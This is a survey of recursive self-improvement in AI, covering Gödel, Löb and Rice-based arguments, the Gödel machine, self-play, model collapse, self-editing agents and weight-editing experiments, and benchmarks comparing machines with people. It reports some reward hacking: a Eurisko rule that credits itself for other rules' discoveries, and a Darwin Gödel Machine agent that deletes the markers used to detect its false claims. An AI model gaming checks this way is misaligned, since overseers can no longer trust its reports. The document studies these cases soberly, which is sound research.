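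Zenil and colleagues tested whether language models stay within that margin of a code that only counts digits. They gave 26 model versions, with up to 35 billion weights, digit sequences from small programs. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median was 36.5 bits behind. This is evidence against the claim that predicting text already makes a model a near-ideal learner. However, the models were fairly small, and no people took the test.

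### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. For such a system *F*, he constructed a sentence *G* about numbers that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove *G*. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that a proof of *G* exists, which contradicts *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

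The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system. If the system is consistent, the machine can't prove the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of a human mind. In his view, upgrades don't help, because if engineers add the Gödel sentence as an axiom, the new system has a new Gödel sentence that it can't prove.

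Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes that *if F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional itself. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody can simply see this for a system as complicated as a human mind or a large AI program. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to identify their own program, and would then not know which Gödel sentence was theirs.

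C. H. Whiteley made the same point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't consistently say so. That doesn't make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Turing had observed in 1950 that a person who beats one machine this way doesn't beat all machines at once, since another may be able to answer.

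Even if Lucas were right about minds, a machine could be far better than people at science or engineering. Mathematicians rarely need to settle the Gödel sentence of the system they work in. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and a machine would lose little by making occasional mistakes, as people do.

### Proving that an upgrade is an improvement

Yampolskiy applies another classic theorem to the search for better programs. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as playing legal chess, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. A program that could do so would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. For any program *M*, one can write a new program that runs *M* and then,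 if *M* stops, plays legal chess. The new program plays chess exactly when *M* stops, so a perfect chess detector would determine whether *M* stops.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every possible program. Human programmers also work without one, by writing programs whose behaviour they can follow and by running tests. Yampolskiy accepts that a system can avoid the theorem by designing its successors deliberately, but adds that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level. That is true in general, but people have long used games to test Stockfish, which plays chess better than they do.

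Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed a program that makes only upgrades it can prove useful. He called it the Gödel machine. It works as follows:

1. It starts with any program for its task, and with a proof searcher that runs alongside.
2. Its axioms describe its hardware, what its makers know about the environment, its own starting code and the rewards it should maximise.
3. The searcher works through possible proofs. It looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more expected reward than carrying on as before.
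4. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the searcher.

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search for other upgrades. A proof that the switch is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for another upgrade. If the axioms are true, every switch the machine makes is the best available in this sense.

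The guarantee doesn't cover how often the machine switches. Some good upgrades may have no proof, because of Gödel's theorem, and others may have proofs too long to find. It is very hard to prove that a new way of training a neural network will bring more reward in a world that the axioms barely describe. Yampolskiy groups the approach with exhaustive searches that are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. People would rarely change anything if they demanded such proofs. The Gödel machine would need people to supply its axioms and rewards, but only at the start.

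### Trusting a successor

A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 poses a problem for machines that rely on proof. Let *T* be a consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic. For any sentence *A*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true", then *T* proves *A*. So *T* can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would prove every sentence, including false ones.

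The proof uses a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *A*". Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, so it proves *A*. This reasoning can be carried out within *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *A*". By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*", so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *A*". That sentence is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*, and therefore proves *A*.

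In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff apply this to a machine that acts only when it has proved that an action serves its goal. The machine tries to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons with the same axioms. It can't foresee every action of a cleverer successor, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents.

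The machine could build a successor that uses weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. That successor must then give its own successor still weaker axioms. If the first machine starts ten levels above basic arithmetic, its descendants are down to basic arithmetic after ten generations. They might be faster, but each would accept fewer proofs than the one before, while a self-improving machine needs successors that accept more.

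Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. Some ways of allowing a machine to trust its successors lead to what Yampolskiy calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it leaves the job to that version, and no version ever presses it.

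Later work replaced proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, however small. They proved that such an assignment exists but gave no practical way to compute it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that is far too slow to use but gradually learns how likely mathematical statements are and comes to trust its own later beliefs.

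Löb's theorem limits what a machine can be certain of, but a machine that tests its successors and accepts some risk doesn't need that certainty. Similarly, mathematicians use their usual axioms even though those axioms, if consistent, can't be used to prove their own consistency. Accepting the risk may be unwise for a machine that could do great harm, which is a reason for people to keep control of its upgrades, but the danger would not stop the machine from becoming more capable.

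### Physical and mathematical ceilings

Yampolskiy's survey identifies some limits that apply to every machine. Once a program plays a game perfectly, as programs now do at checkers, it can't improve at that game. No amount of intelligence will solve the halting problem. Any computer also needs matter and energy, and signals in it can't travel faster than light.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) responds to similar limits that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had raised against an intelligence explosion. He argues that superintelligence doesn't require solving unsolvable problems, since there are solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Shrinking gains also don't have to produce a ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Whether real improvements shrink this slowly or faster is an empirical question.

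The physical limits on computing speed are extremely high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Moravec estimated that the human brain, which weighs more than a kilogram, performs 10¹⁴.

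## Experiments with systems that train or rewrite themselves

Physical limits leave machines plenty of room to improve themselves. Since Samuel's checkers program in the 1950s, researchers have tested how far real systems can do so. In a typical experiment, a system changes one part of itself, such as its weights or its code, while people keep the rest fixed. People also nearly always choose the score used to judge whether a change is an improvement.

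### Training without human examples

Samuel's program depended on features of the board that he had listed himself. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), had no such list and no human games to copy. It started with random weights and the rules of Go. Its network read a position and produced a probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a*, along with an estimate *v* of who would win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program used the network to search 1,600 possible continuations. The search usually gave better move probabilities, π(*a*), than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

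(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term improves the estimate of who is winning, and the second brings the network's first guess closer to the result of the search. A better network then guides a better search, so the process fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, though only for Go.

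After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games. It won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the roughly 87 expected from the difference in ratings.

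The researchers designed the network, the search and the training method, and none of these changed during the run. The gains slowed well before the 40 days ended. Self-play can also leave weaknesses that the program never discovers. KataGo trains in a similar way and plays far better than any person, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. Amateurs can beat that opponent, which beats KataGo only by setting up an unusual pattern of surrounded stones that KataGo misjudges.

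Ordinary text has no equivalent of the rules that decide who has won a game of Go. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then training each new generation on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

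Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse doesn't happen if each generation trains on all the earlier data as well as the new text. The reason is easiest to see if each model only has to estimate one unknown number by averaging its data. The first model sees real measurements, and its estimate has a random error with variance *V*. It then generates a batch of new data, whose average misses the model's estimate by another random error of the same size. If each model uses only the latest batch, the errors pile up, and after *n* generations the variance is *nV*. If each model averages all the batches so far, the *n*th batch counts for only 1/*n* of the total, and the variance is

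*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.65*V*. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times the first model's error in one case and 1.28 times in the other.

Even with all the data, the later models are slightly worse than the first. Keeping the original data prevents decay, but it doesn't give a model a way to learn which of its outputs are better. AlphaGo Zero could learn this from winning and losing games.

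In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) tries to get real gains from machine-made data. Yang writes that language models are "fundamentally capped by their human creators" in three ways. They learn inefficiently from small collections of text, they rely on a finite stock of human writing, and their training methods are limited to algorithms that people can find. This is close to the dependence argument, but Yang devotes a chapter to each cap and treats it as an engineering problem.

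EntiGraph, the method for small collections, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a text and then write about how they relate to one another. Fifty items give 1,225 pairs, so a short text can yield a lot of material. In the 2024 paper behind this chapter, Yang and colleagues turned 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million tokens. After training on these, a small model correctly answered 56.2% of questions about the texts without being shown the texts, up from 39.5%. But GPT-4, a much stronger model, wrote the added text, so the small model wasn't improving by itself.

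In a 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a model's own training data and trained a model to write one when given the other. The model then wrote a large new collection of documents, and they trained on the old and new text together. They reported that this method delivered up to 60% of the gain they could get from 20 times as much real text.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to training code, which an automatic system then ran and scored. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. People competing on a public leaderboard for a similar task had already got below three minutes. The search also raised another model's maths score from 48.0% to 69.4%. In most runs, the ideas soon stopped improving. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train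 a model to propose higher-scoring ideas, it settled on a few simple ones, which raised the average score but not the best score.

In all three chapters, quantity makes up for lower quality. A page of machine-written text or a machine-proposed algorithm is usually worse than a good researcher's, but a computer can produce far more of them. This works best when an automatic test can pick out the good ones, as in the last chapter. That chapter also comes closest to self-upgrading, although the language models that proposed the ideas did not themselves improve.

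### Rewriting code

Douglas Lenat tried something similar in the early 1980s with Eurisko, the program that Hall thought had come closer than most to sustained self-improvement. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb Lenat had written. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, but its discoveries tapered off because the rules worked better on the simple ideas it started with than on those it had reached. Lenat built Eurisko to invent new rules. It stored each rule as a record with separate entries for when the rule applies, what it does and how useful it has been, so rules could edit other rules, or even themselves.

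Eurisko had its best-known success in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. It tested designs in simulated battles, and its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again the next year. However, Lenat regularly reviewed its results and threw out bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

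In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why such programs stop making progress. AM made new concepts by altering short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a program for one concept often gives another meaningful concept. Rules of thumb are longer and less tidy, so most small changes make them useless. Eurisko's scoring also went wrong when one rule earned a top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat decided that the program needed far more knowledge of the world, and he went on to lead Cyc, a project in which people spent decades entering that knowledge by hand.

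Ashby's mechanism requires variations worth testing and a reliable test, and Eurisko ran short of both. Language models have made useful variations much easier to produce, because they can propose sensible changes to a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, uses them to edit the code of a programming agent. The Gödel machine would require a proof that a change is useful, but this system tests the change instead. Its archive starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive writes a modified version of its own software, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks. Working versions join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

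After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights did not change.

The researchers also measured how much of the gain required recursion. In one comparison, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never made further improvements, and the best resulting agent scored 39%. By this measure, 19 of the 30 points came from trying many changes and keeping the good ones, and 11 from using better agents as editors. A run that kept only the latest version instead of an archive reached 23%.

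The system also had a problem much like Eurisko's. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded agents for not falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

People had also written the step that told each agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that this fixed step holds the system back. They add that the system's success depends on its task being programming, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own program, while one that got better at writing poetry would not. Their alternative, the hyperagent, is a single program containing an agent that does the task and a "meta agent" that can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

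People still supply the frozen language model, the tasks and the scoring. In the main experiments they also fix the rule for choosing which hyperagent to modify next, a rule that favours those with high scores and few working offspring. On programming, the gains were about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gives results for two other tasks. Accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, and a score for designing the rewards that train a robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Random guessing would get about half of the accept-or-reject predictions right, so a starting score of zero suggests that the first agent wasn't giving usable answers, and part of the gain in accuracy probably came from answering in the right format.

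The more informative experiment tests whether the gains carry over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics build agents for grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. According to the March version, the hyperagents raised the grading score by 0.63 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within 50 modifications, while meta agents from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine did not raise it. Almost all of the gain came from the transferred meta agent rather than from the agent that had done the earlier tasks.

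This is the best evidence among these systems that a machine can improve the way it improves itself. The hyperagents' inventions included a memory that persists between rounds and a record of how well earlier versions had performed. These are useful, but any software team would think of them, and a system that already has a memory can't gain much by inventing one again. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

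### Rewriting weights

The language model inside a hyperagent is no more capable after a run than before it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model change its weights by generating its own training data. Given a passage, the model produces a "self-edit", such as a list of things that follow from the passage, sometimes with settings for the training run. Ordinary training on this text then updates the weights. If the updated model answers questions better, reinforcement learning makes that kind of self-edit more likely.

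When the model had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it, it got 33.5% right after training on the passage itself and 47.0% right after training on SEAL's self-edits. People supplied the passages, the questions and the training method. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that after repeated self-edits, the model got considerably worse at earlier tasks because new information overwrote old. A system with that problem can keep changing without getting better overall.

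In SEAL, a training algorithm still calculates the new weights. A blog post of 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT describes having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit weights directly, which they call weight-space programming. Astra edited another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rather than itself. This model has 0.8 billion weights and often repeated itself until it ran out of space. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that this happened in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Astra could run code and had up to 50 rounds to run the small model on practice problems. It traced the repetition to two of the model's layers and weakened the signal there by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

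After this tiny change, the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%, so the model was finishing many more of its answers. The sixfold rise in its score therefore doesn't mean that it became six times better at maths. When Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself, that model's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi's team concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has but may not create new abilities. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, add that the gain shrinks sharply when the model samples its words with other settings, and that the MIT post didn't test recursive self-improvement.

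Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, did reproduce another of the post's results. Astra wrote the weights of small networks that play the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the post. Astra seems to work out a strategy and then translate it into weights, as a compiler translates a program. Two models independently turned one of these networks back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried.

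The method does much worse when nobody knows a short program for the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time on average. A network of the same shape reached 96.7% after normal training, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%. This is a serious limitation because most of the ability of large language models comes from weights that nobody knows how to write as a program.

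Editing large models is also harder. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. *WeightBench* (2026), which strictly limits trial and error, found that current models lack the precision to patch or compress language models without badly damaging them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that an edit that raises a test score may come from search rather than from understanding the network. A successful search would still count as a machine upgrading itself, but searching might need much more compute as models grow.

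Two weeks after the MIT post, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) published a preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which they let a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 edit its own weights. The model also had access to its graded answers on practice maths problems and to a workspace for running code. In each session it could run code up to 200 times and test itself in up to 20 runs. The workspace blocked all the usual training methods, so every change had to come from code that the model wrote.

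In one session, the model started from the fact that 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. It then compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, for finished and unfinished answers. They differed along a certain direction, *u*, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The model replaced each of two weight matrices *W* in layer 8 with

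*W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

For an input *x*, the old matrix's output has a component *u*ᵀ*Wx* along the direction *u*. Because *u*ᵀ*u* = 1, the new matrix scales that component by 0.95 and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a gain that luck alone would produce about 4% of the time.

The larger gains came from a second version of the experiment, in which an automatic test on reserved problems checked each edit before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. With this change, fewer answers ran out of space, so at least part of the gain again came from finishing work that the model could already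 do.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every session started from the model's original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one. They write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, which could suggest, wrongly, that each improvement built on the last. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the three gains as 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, all measured from the same starting point. Even if the sessions were unrelated, three different gains would come in rising order one time in six. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November.

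A second experiment tested whether the model could find a fault in a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with noise, which lowered its problem-solving accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times as large as the median weight in its matrix and capped such extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lowered accuracy by changing the other 19 matrices.

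Smaller models failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion weights made no edits. The versions with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may be right, but they tested self-improvement in only one session for each smaller model. At the length limit shared by all four sizes, the largest model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

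The table sets out what each system could change and how far it got.

| System | What it changed | What people kept fixed | Measured gain | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Its weights | Rules of Go, network design, search, training method | Won 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol | Gains slowed within 40 days, and it could only play Go |
| Language models trained on their predecessors' text | Weights, over several generations | Model design, training method | None | Text decayed into nonsense unless original data stayed in |
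| EntiGraph | Training data | Source texts, writing model, training method | 39.5% to 56.2% on questions about the texts | Relied on a stronger model to write the data |
| Yang's bootstrapped pretraining | Training data | Original text, model design, training method | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much real text | Fell short of real text |
| Automated search for algorithms | Training code for other models | Starting code, scores, proposing models | 35.9 to 19.7 minutes; 48.0% to 69.4% | Ideas soon stopped improving in most runs |
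| Eurisko | Its rules of thumb | Starting rules and simulator, with Lenat removing bad ideas | Won two national tournaments | Ran out of useful new rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code | Language model, tasks, scoring, step that chose what to improve | 20% to 50%; 14.2% to 30.7% | Run ended after 80 rounds |
| Hyperagents | Its code, including the part that makes changes | Language model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents | 0% to 71% on paper review; 0.06 to 0.37 on robot rewards | Run ended, with no sign yet of acceleration |
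| SEAL | Its weights, through training data it wrote | Passages, questions, training method | 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about a passage | Later edits damaged earlier learning |
| GPT-6 Astra editing Qwen3.5-0.8B | Another model's weights | Practice problems, tools, number of test runs | 7.9% to 48.1% | Little gain on a model that didn't repeat itself |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Its own weights | Practice problems, tools, automatic test, number of test runs | 57.2% to 63.8% | Five of eight sessions withdrawn, and gains did not build on one another |

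### What short runs can show

A test with a maximum score of 100% can't show unbounded improvement. An open-ended scale such as the Elo rating avoids this problem, but a short run still can't show whether improvement will continue. Suppose one system gains 10 points in its first round and each later gain is 90% of the one before (10, 9, 8.1). Its total gain will never exceed 100 points. Another system gains 10/(1 + 0.1*k*) points in round *k*, counting from zero (10, 9.1, 8.3), and its total gain has no limit. After five rounds, the first system has gained 41.0 points and the second 42.3. A test with 200 tasks has a typical error of about 3.5 points when the score is near 50%, so a test of that precision couldn't distinguish the two systems.

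These runs can't show that self-improvement has a ceiling, because several ended after a number of rounds the researchers had fixed in advance, and the systems that rewrote their own code couldn't retrain their language model. A system that could do both might improve further, or it might forget what it had learned earlier, as SEAL did.

Choosing the best of many variants can also make an improvement look larger than it is. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20% and each attempted 200 tasks, the luckiest would score about 27%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points is much too large to explain this way, but a gain of a few points after a long search could be luck alone. Testing on problems that played no part in the selection, like the 490 that Fan and colleagues used, removes this error, but it can't establish whether the score measures what people wanted to improve.

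Even a short run can test whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Researchers can give the original and improved versions the same budget and see which achieves more. The improved versions did better in two such comparisons, the Darwin Gödel Machine's (50% against 39%) and the transfer of hyperagents to maths grading. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many rounds, with new tasks each time, to find out whether the advantage grows, shrinks or levels off. As a first step for their own system, Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session on itself.

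## Tests and surveys comparing machines with people

The experiments on self-improvement mostly compare a system with earlier versions of itself. To find out whether machines have surpassed people, researchers have to give both the same tasks. People still help upgrade every model in these tests, so a model that outperforms its makers at a task is, like the chess engines, a counterexample to premise 2 of the dependence argument. It is harder to test whether machines outperform people in general.

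### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 problems, or 13%, in late 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's newest model.

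Some of that rise came from corrections to the test. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In June it corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed twelve, about two in five of the total. Digital Applied (2026) notes that all scores then rose, which suggests that the old version had marked correct answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on the corrected Tier 4, a fairer figure than 38% to compare with Astra's 98%.

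OpenAI's models may also have trained on some of the test problems, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Training on those problems should raise a model's score on them, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems that Epoch held back. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance. The result is some evidence that leaked problems didn't raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but it doesn't cover Astra.

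Epoch's human baseline comes from easier problems. In a contest it held in 2025, teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours and internet access, and solved about 19% of the problems on average. Specialists given weeks would do far better in their own fields, but almost no one could solve nearly all of a set that covers so much of mathematics. The engineers who upgraded Astra presumably couldn't, so their mathematical ability did not limit the machine's. Still, the test is scored on final answers, not proofs, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

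Upgrades seem to have mattered more than extra attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that the share of problems it had solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled all of Epoch's runs across every model and estimated that unlimited attempts would leave over 30% of the problems unsolved. Newer models have since scored about 87% on the three easier tiers, though again on the corrected problems.

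### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The non-profit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat than a typical person's performance.

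ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models and keeps only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness.

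TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained about the harness. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes the gain to settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense long sessions.

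The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with one another, but I think the adapter is at least as fair for comparing a machine with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. People also upgrade the surrounding software, so it would be odd to leave it out of the machine's score. Either way, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game.

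### Persuasion

Researchers test persuasion by measuring how far people change their minds, since there are no correct answers to score. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

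The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later round, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their conversations, and they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. That is closer to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast, than to a deeper understanding of people. Outside an experiment, though, the AI doesn't have to be limited this way.

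The machines also did better at raising money. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable on a new donation about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. All of these conversations were typed and between strangers, so they don't show that a machine would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a good speaker in a room.

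### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend held, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

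People did much better than GPT-4o at predicting whether particular advances in AI would happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a test in which both were given the same evidence about 100 events. People got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, little better than guessing. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about models two years newer.

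### Reliability

A model that can sometimes do a long task may still fail at much shorter ones. METR measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and fitting a curve to a model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so Opus ranks higher at 50% success and Codex-Max ranks higher at 80%. Opus's two figures imply that *β* is about 0.58. On the same curve, Opus would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person about seven seconds,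 though I wouldn't trust the curve for tasks that short.

A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), thought that the 50% horizon was doubling about every four months and that a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, less than two doublings from 40, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work like an employee for 16 hours. People also fail at long tasks, and METR counts only the times of those who finished.

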